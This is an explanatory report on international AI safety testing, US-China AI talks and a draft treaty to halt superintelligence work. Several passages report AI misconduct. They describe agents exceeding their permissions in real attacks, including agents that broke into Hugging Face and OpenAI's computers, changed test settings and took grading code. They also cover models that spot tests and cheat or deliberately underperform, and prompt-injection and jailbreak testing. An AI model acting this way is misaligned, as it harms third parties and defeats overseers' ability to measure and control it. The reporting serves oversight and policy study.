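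China is not a member of the network of national AI safety institutes. Chinese universities and research institutes launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but it is not a member either. Chinese and American testers would have to compare methods through their governments' separate dialogue on AI.

The three exercises grew more ambitious each time:

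| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model on maths, reading and general knowledge | Britain, Singapore, United States |
| February 2025 | Two models on harmful requests in ten languages, and one of them on hacking | Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore |
| July 2025 | AI agents on fraud, data leaks and hacking | Australia, Britain, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea |

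### November 2024: one model, three different scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They used old, easy tests because they wanted to learn how to work together rather than produce new results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores.

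| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, first result (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School maths, after checking (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and the model's answers to find out why the maths scores differed. They had used different methods to extract the final answers from the model's text, and had set different limits on the length of its working. Singapore corrected its result, which brought all three scores within two points of each other.

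The gap in reading comprehension had another cause, the instructions each team gave the model. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. The teams used the F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers that are right and R is the share of the right answers that it finds. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, although each team put its own margin of error below half a point. Repeating the test in one laboratory would not have revealed this difference.

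All three reading scores are correct, since they measure how well the same model does with different amounts of help. But if a treaty banned models that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, and the scores differed this much, the American institute would report a violation and the British institute would clear the same model, both in good faith. Governments that wanted such a limit would have to agree on the instructions as well as the questions.

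### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise examined safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights are public, with up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its own rules). Singapore ran all the tests, while the other institutes translated prompts and graded answers in languages their staff knew. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

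Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model was which. Answers in most languages were somewhat less safe than those in English, but scored within about 10 to 15 points of them. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, one by about 8 points and the other by 14.

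The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers, to see whether it could replace human graders. Its grades differed from the human grades on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The tested model mentioned legal concerns but explained what the test required, and the AI grader accepted this answer although the human grader did not.

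Human grading also had problems. Canada graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. A grader applying another country's law could have reached a different verdict on the same answer.

Britain led a separate part of the exercise, on hacking, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Testers ran Mistral Large through 40 tasks from Cybench, a public test, ten times each in English and Korean, and through 13,000 French-designed prompts, also ten times each. This time the members had agreed on instructions and software beforehand, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results.

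### July 2025: AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser to complete a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that the agents' actions had no real-world effects. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the user's request was harmless, but a web page or file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else.

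A large model with private weights passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller model with public weights passed 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than those in the February exercise, but they make the models look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

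A model's poor ability could also make it look safe. The smaller model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team concluded that this was because it was worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable, so a government that relied on today's Farsi results could underestimate the risk from the next model.

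Teams again got different results from the same test. The Canadian team reported an English pass rate of 57% for the larger model, while the French team reported 60%. Two AI graders disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Australia, Britain and the EU ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two more models on puzzles in which an agent has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. The models solved 67.5% and 56.5% of an easier set, but only 10.5% and 8.2% of the harder Cybench tasks. Doubling the amount of text the models could process on each attempt made almost no difference.

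The tests had faults. A keyword search found signs of a technical problem, such as a missing file or a failed connection, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Mistakes like these make a model look less dangerous than it is. Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves about which of the two models did worse when its output was more random.

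### Who could check whose work

A joint test is easiest to check when several institutes run the same model. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean teams found out why their maths scores differed because each had its own results to compare. In the later language tests, Singapore ran nearly everything, which was more efficient but gave the others less to compare with.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise, although the records may be incomplete. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in February 2025 and wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the July exercise, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found no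 documented right for Kenya to repeat the test.

The idea that partners in a joint project can see for themselves what they have built is therefore only partly true here. Kenya and Canada could read the models' answers, but they had to trust that the leading institute had set up the test properly. In July 2025, Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's grading of the English answers, but most languages in the February exercise had few graders and little cross-checking.

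### Tests by pairs of institutes

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research and access to models, according to UK AISI. Their first joint test of a company's model before release was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, and is described in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published in November 2024. The test was joint only in a loose sense, since MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". Such tests cover more ground, but they do not show whether two laboratories would get the same answer.

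In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that they had tested OpenAI's o1 model for skills in biology, hacking, software and AI development. The network's exercises have never covered biology.

In their latest joint test, in July 2026, the two institutes assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The evaluators had given it a way into the network, which was deliberately vulnerable. In another set of 41 tasks, it never fully exploited a weakness, while the leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier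 US models by a wide margin*.

Here two allies jointly tested a competitor's model, which they could do because Moonshot had made it publicly available. Their test shows nothing about models that Chinese companies keep private, which are the ones that would matter most if China had promised to pause.

South Korea and Singapore have since tested whether agents leak sensitive data while doing everyday office tasks, as described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Britain also agreed in May and June 2026 to work more closely with Australia and Germany.

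### What happens when a member drops out

Joint testing has already continued without one member, the United States. It helped lead the November 2024 exercise, contributed only comments on the hacking results in February 2025, and took no part in July 2025. The other nine members went ahead with the July exercise, the network's largest at the time, and ran Cybench with software that the American institute had published.

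The United States lost its say in how the July tests worked, but it could read the results for free like everyone else. This free riding did the other participants little harm. They had no reason to suspect that the Americans were using their absence to get ahead, because skipping a test does not make a government's models more capable. If the United States had withdrawn from inspections under an AI pause, the other parties would have had to assume that it might be training a forbidden model.

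The institutes' contributions are also quick to make and easy to see. A missing translation delays testing in one language for a few weeks, unlike a missing magnet, which can delay the entire ITER fusion project. Members need one another mainly for their native speakers, because AI graders still make too many mistakes.

### Access, secrets and the freedom to ignore the results

British and American institutes have tested unreleased models with the companies' consent. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may also provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the models would do without them. An institute could hardly share this access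 with nine foreign partners unless the company agreed. All the models the network has named had public weights, so outsiders could have tested them too.

Secrecy limits which subjects institutes can test together, especially when tests concern biological weapons. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold data on weapons and hacking, and details of how they broke a model's safeguards. Britain and the United States trust each other enough to work together on biology. Rivals would probably have to start with less sensitive subjects, from which they would learn little about the worst dangers.

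Good testing also involves getting the best performance out of a model, which evaluators call elicitation. The American team's careful instructions raised the reading score by almost ten points without changing the model. A partner could use the same techniques to make its own models more useful. So far the risk looks small, because the network publishes its advice and most of it covers basics such as choosing tests and keeping records. The risk would grow if institutes began to share their best methods for drawing out dangerous skills.

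The largest limit of joint testing is that nobody has to act on the results. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but others decide how to respond. The February 2025 summary warned readers not to treat the findings as a judgement on whether any model was safe to release. The institutes have not agreed on a score that would stop a release, and they hide which model did worse, so its developer avoids even public embarrassment.

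Testing can also cause harm directly. In 2026, during a routine test of hacking skills at UK AISI, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened its security. A joint programme that gave more institutes access to dangerous models would require each one to contain the agents it tests.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also produced a joint review of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report. Independent experts write it under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. UK AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. China, which is not in the testing network, nominated a member of the panel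 for the 2025 edition.

The report summarises research without recommending particular policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can support it more easily. Like the joint tests, it does not oblige them to act.

The 2026 edition warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The network had already seen early signs of this in the English tasks of July 2025, when graders noticed at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. A year later, UK AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking skill.

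Governments could respond by building more realistic tests together, and the network's planned guidance on agents may help. But a limit that applied only to models with dangerous test scores would be easy to evade if a model could recognise the test and deliberately underperform. A compute cap avoids this weakness because the amount of computing that goes into a model does not depend on how the model behaves.

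## The US-China dialogue on AI and its incident channel

China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so the American and Chinese governments discuss AI mainly in direct talks. They held one round in 2024, stopped for more than two years, and resumed in September 2026. The talks have produced a promise to keep meeting and a plan for a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither government has promised to slow its development of AI.

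### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In separate accounts of the meeting, the US government said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Sun Chenghao (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, described the meeting as a cautious but meaningful step that made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. This description was too favorable, since the next round did not take place until 28 months later.

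Biden and Xi themselves made one more advance in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment.

Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first conversation in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* quotes the Chinese commerce ministry calling it the first dialogue on AI within the trade talks. Bessent said the two sides wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such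 as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the wording on AI from the White House fact sheet, which contains three points:

- The two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI.
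- The next exchange would take place by November 2026.
- They would set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides would also share methods for testing models in that month's round, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He hoped for exchanges on how each country tests models before release. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi met three days later in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

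It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) by the Xinhua reporters Yang Yijun and Wang Pan, contains nothing about one. Bessent did not announce one either when he described the trip's results on American television the next day. By early December neither government appeared to have published an agenda, a list of participants or any result on model testing. The leaders' conversation about AI may have replaced the round, since the White House had promised only an "exchange" by November.

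Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

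### How the American and Chinese accounts differ

The two governments have not published a joint text on AI in 2026. Each has described the results in its own words:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Dialogue on AI |
| Next round after September | By November | In November |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | AI-related incidents |
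| Military AI, November | Leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

The difference in names comes from Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which reports the same results, uses only "AI". The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting uses the Chinese term for superintelligence in Trump's remarks and the term for artificial intelligence in Xi's. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the channel to AI far beyond today's commercial models.

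The difference over military AI matters more. In 2024 each government published the nuclear commitment, so either could later hold the other to it. The 2026 pledge rests on Bessent's description of a private conversation, which he described in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the same interview that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target or software fires at incoming missiles. The second could allow both without it, as long as a person had ordered the operation.

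None of these texts limits how large a model either country may train, how much compute it may use or when it may release its models. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the pledge on military AI, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump used the Shenzhen summit to reject global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi spoke of preventing AI risks through communication and coordination, which would not require China to slow down either.

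### Why both sides could accept the nuclear statement

The 2024 statement is mutual restraint without verification. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to see how much a computer contributes to a decision. Even a visit might not show how much humans really decide, because an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is still, on paper, a human in control. Command systems are also among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms, any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would almost certainly reveal too much to be safe.

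Both governments could accept the statement anyway because neither has much reason to break it. A country that secretly let an AI system decide when to launch nuclear weapons would gain little over its rival and would risk starting a war by error. The United States had already promised, in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. China has long said it will never use nuclear weapons first, which leaves it less need for split-second launches.

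A government may cheat because it fears a surprise attack on its leaders and wants a system that retaliates without them. The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s, called Perimeter. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), its designers considered full automation but left the final decision to officers in a bunker, despite the strong motive to automate it.

The statement also leaves out the uses of AI that armed forces are most likely to want. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not AI that analyses satellite images, warns of incoming missiles or recommends targets. A false warning from such a system could still push a human leader towards using nuclear weapons. These uses would be harder to restrict because they offer military advantages and a rival could continue them in secret.

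The same problem would affect a broad version of the Shenzhen pledge. A side that let its drones or air defences fire without waiting for a person would react faster in battle than one that didn't, so each would be tempted to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe found that states almost never agree on limits for such technologies. Bessent's narrower version, which covers only major operations, is easier to accept because, as with the nuclear statement, political leaders want to make those decisions themselves.

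Officials in either country can still cite the nuclear statement against a proposal to automate more of the nuclear command system, and the two governments can build on it. But their agreement on it is poor evidence that they could agree to pause AI development without verification, because secretly breaking a pause could give one side a decisive lead.

### An accident the channel might carry

The incident channel is a very small joint project that would need little more than some staff, equipment and time. It might carry reports of accidents like the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were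 supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

On 19 July, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five of the same agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

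If the agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead, Chinese security staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intrusions from a leading American company's computers. They might reasonably have suspected the American government, which has its own hackers. From an early message through the channel, they could have learned that the attack was an accident, which computers it came from, when it started and whether OpenAI had stopped it. They could have used these details to block the intrusions, and Chinese leaders would have had a reason not to retaliate.

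METR's account appeared in August, and by then any retaliation could already have happened. The main thing the channel could add is a faster warning, since China would eventually learn of most large American incidents from the press.

### Thresholds and staff

The governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September announcement left open which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own country's models is involved in a serious incident.

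The rule for reporting nuclear accidents offers a model for a threshold. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement for almost three days, until after staff at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which requires a state to report an accident if radioactive material may cross a border in an amount that could affect safety in another country. Because the test concerns the effect on other countries, states do not have to judge how embarrassing or unusual the accident was.

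An equivalent rule for AI could require a report whenever a model acted, or might have acted, without permission on computers in the other country. This would cover the imagined attack on a Chinese platform. It would cover the real break-in only if it affected Chinese users of Hugging Face, which is likely enough to justify a warning because many Chinese developers publish their models there. It would not cover the agents on OpenAI's own research computers. A lower threshold would cover such early signs of danger, but would also demand much more from companies that guard their internal research.

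An incident channel is useful only if the other side answers. After Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, operators sent test messages every hour to check that it worked. By contrast, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

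The people on duty for an AI incident channel would need to understand an incident well enough to explain it within hours. Neither government has said who these people will be or what should happen after an alert. Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither the US Treasury nor China's trade officials test AI models. CAISI, the American testing institute, has the technical staff, but its duty officers would still need authority to contact a rival government at night.

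The governments also depend on companies to report incidents. A California law signed in 2025 gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. An alert based on a report filed 15 days after an incident would be of little use to anyone under attack.

### A reason to report one's own accident

A state that reports an accident pays a price. It embarrasses one of its leading companies, may give the company's critics evidence for a lawsuit, and shows a rival both what its models can do and where its security failed. Call this cost c. A state that stays silent pays nothing if nobody finds out. If the rival does find out, the state pays c anyway, plus an extra cost m, because the rival will now suspect that the attack was deliberate. If d is the probability of discovery, silence costs d(c + m) on average. Reporting is the better choice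 when this is larger than c, so when

d > c/(c + m).

If the suspicion would be three times as harmful as the embarrassment, a state should report any accident that has more than a one in four chance of being discovered. If the suspicion would be only half as harmful, the threshold rises to two in three.

These thresholds are easy to reach when an AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers, since the victim is likely to notice, but hard to reach when an accident happens inside a laboratory. The channel will therefore tend to speed up news that would have come out anyway. That is enough to prevent a misunderstanding, but states would learn little from it about near misses, which could warn them of larger accidents.

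The formula also implies two ways to get more reports. The governments could lower c by keeping reports confidential and promising not to use them as grounds for sanctions or export controls. They could raise d by improving their ability to trace attacks. The American government would have difficulty keeping reports confidential if a state such as California wanted the information for a lawsuit.

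Although the channel is a joint project, neither partner can easily tell whether the other is contributing. ITER's engineers know when a magnet has not arrived, but if China sent no alerts for a year, American officials could not tell whether there had been no serious accidents or China had hidden them. The harm would be limited, because hiding accidents does not give a country a lead the way hiding a training run does. The United States would still lack China's warnings, as it does today.

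False reports could do more damage. A government could order a cyberattack and then use the channel to blame it on runaway agents. The other government would need evidence, such as records of the agents' actions, and METR's investigation shows that outsiders can reconstruct an incident from such records. But OpenAI would be unlikely to show its records to Chinese officials. If the two governments could find a neutral investigator they both trusted, that investigator might be able to examine the records.

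### Supporters and sceptics

Shortly before the September summit, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, made one of the fullest cases for the talks in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), the Chinese version of an essay in *Foreign Policy*. She pointed out that accidents with frontier models had become more common while the two governments had not talked officially about AI for two years. She did not expect the dialogue to end their rivalry, but she thought it could build confidence between technical experts and stop competition from turning into a crisis. Her evidence that the two sides were converging included public remarks on safety by the heads of Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. These remarks show that companies on both sides take the problem seriously, but they do not bind either government.

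Diao Daming of Renmin University was more optimistic, telling Chinese state radio in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) that the two countries could act as twin engines for global AI governance. That goes well beyond what they have agreed to, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global regulation.

Other Chinese commentators distrusted American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and analysts said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July and expected further American controls, which came in November as new chip restrictions. Bessent seems more confident than these commentators think, since he said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips.

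American interest in the talks is also open to doubt. Berkowitz noted that Trump has said beating China matters most in AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), a forum of China specialists at Stanford, thought the friendlier language of the May summit would last only if the Trump administration stayed as pragmatic as it had been in the preceding months.

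Just before the Beijing summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. After three summits, their progress is still mostly procedural. Unofficial contacts have a longer record: Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 meetings on AI and international security since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a Tsinghua report. Experts from the two countries have also gone further than their governments, writing together about how to verify limits on AI.

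China's commerce ministry expects the follow-up on AI to stay within the trade talks. This gives the dialogue a regular forum, which the Geneva talks never had, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could then interrupt the discussion of AI accidents, much as the war in Ukraine ended any chance of restarting nuclear inspections.

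## The draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would stop the United States and China from making AI more capable. It has fifteen articles with commentary and is the most complete text so far of an AI agreement based on mutual restraint. American and Chinese officials are still working out which AI accidents they should tell each other about.

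The treaty would prohibit artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could never use that definition as a test, because a positive result would come too late, so the treaty would also ban the work that leads towards such an AI, mainly large training runs and research into more efficient methods.

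People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialised systems for tasks such as driving or medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban only after safety researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods work. They also suggest having a globally monitored project in place to develop AI further, so the restraint would end in something close to a joint project.

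### Limits on training compute

The treaty sets its limits in FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Scher and Lisa Thiergart explained this choice in an earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Ideally, an international body might approve each model based on a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe, but they thought the science of AI safety was too immature for this, so they used compute as a stand-in.

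| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No restrictions |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would have to show its code and training data to the treaty's technical body and estimate how much compute the run would use. An American and a Chinese inspector in the company's data centre would both have to check that the run used only methods on an approved list, then approve it in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

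A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these models are public and cannot be recalled, but the limit would prevent large improvements to them.

The main ban would affect developers immediately, because existing models already exceed its training limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The 1974 limit on nuclear tests, by contrast, was so high that it interfered little with either side's weapons programme. A closer precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

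### Why the treaty also limits research

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

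Ansari (2026) reviews this objection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Developers can improve a model after training, for example by giving it more computing time to work on each answer, which a limit on training does not cover. Hooker, whom Ansari cites, considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Scher and colleagues' first reply is that the limits could change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. But lower limits would bring many more small sites under the treaty, and small sites are the hardest to find.

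Their other reply is to ban research that would make training more efficient. The treaty would restrict four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose models
- methods for training a model outside monitored data centres
- better ways of making AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

The technical body would decide which projects governments should ban and which they should only monitor. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching banned research. Scher and colleagues call these restrictions unfortunate but necessary.

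Enforcement would depend on knowing what researchers are doing. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from banned ones. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. They expect most researchers to obey the law. Governments could also pay experts to work on something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

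The treaty is weakest at policing research that needs little equipment. It has the same problem as the Biological Weapons Convention, since inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the work. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. They hope insiders will report secret projects, and the treaty would offer informants asylum. Staff who believed superintelligence could kill them might well come forward, but Biopreparat, part of the huge Soviet biological weapons programme, went 14 years without a defector.

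The ban would also meet legal resistance. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, and in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question.

A research ban could not remove the abilities of existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That judgement was soon out of date. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If existing models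 can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much more intrusive. The treaty would need stronger rules on use before governments could rely on it.

### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would start as the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Either could veto the decisions of the technical body. Other states could join the treaty but would vote only if the Council admitted them as members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

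The consensus rule creates a serious problem because it would let China and the United States each block inspections on its own territory. A government that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. But the Council could make that call only if both members agreed. The Soviet Union had a similar power to veto investigations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

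Scher and colleagues also expect both governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. A veto would itself be suspicious. But the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile showed that good intelligence does not make a violator stop. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to accept the uncertainty, impose sanctions or use force, and China would face the same choice if the United States refused one.

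The treaty would also put pressure on states that stayed outside. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Companies in those states could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, but members could cut off that access too. Access to chips would therefore be a reason to join, much as access to CERN's machines is a reason to join CERN.

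If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a member could take "Protective Actions" against anyone, including another member, if it had credible evidence that they were working towards superintelligence. It could sabotage, seize or bomb data centres. It would have to explain itself publicly, limit the action to stopping the project, and end it once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action, but if its findings required consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

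Scher and colleagues point out that states already carry out such attacks. The United States and Israel, for example, bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas bombing a data centre in the United States, China or Russia could start a nuclear war. The threat would therefore be least credible against the states best able to build superintelligence.

A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Even then, other members could act against it. These terms are much stricter than those of earlier treaties, and a government that had decided to race to superintelligence would probably ignore them. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 despite the prospect of sanctions.

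### Finding, tracking and monitoring chips

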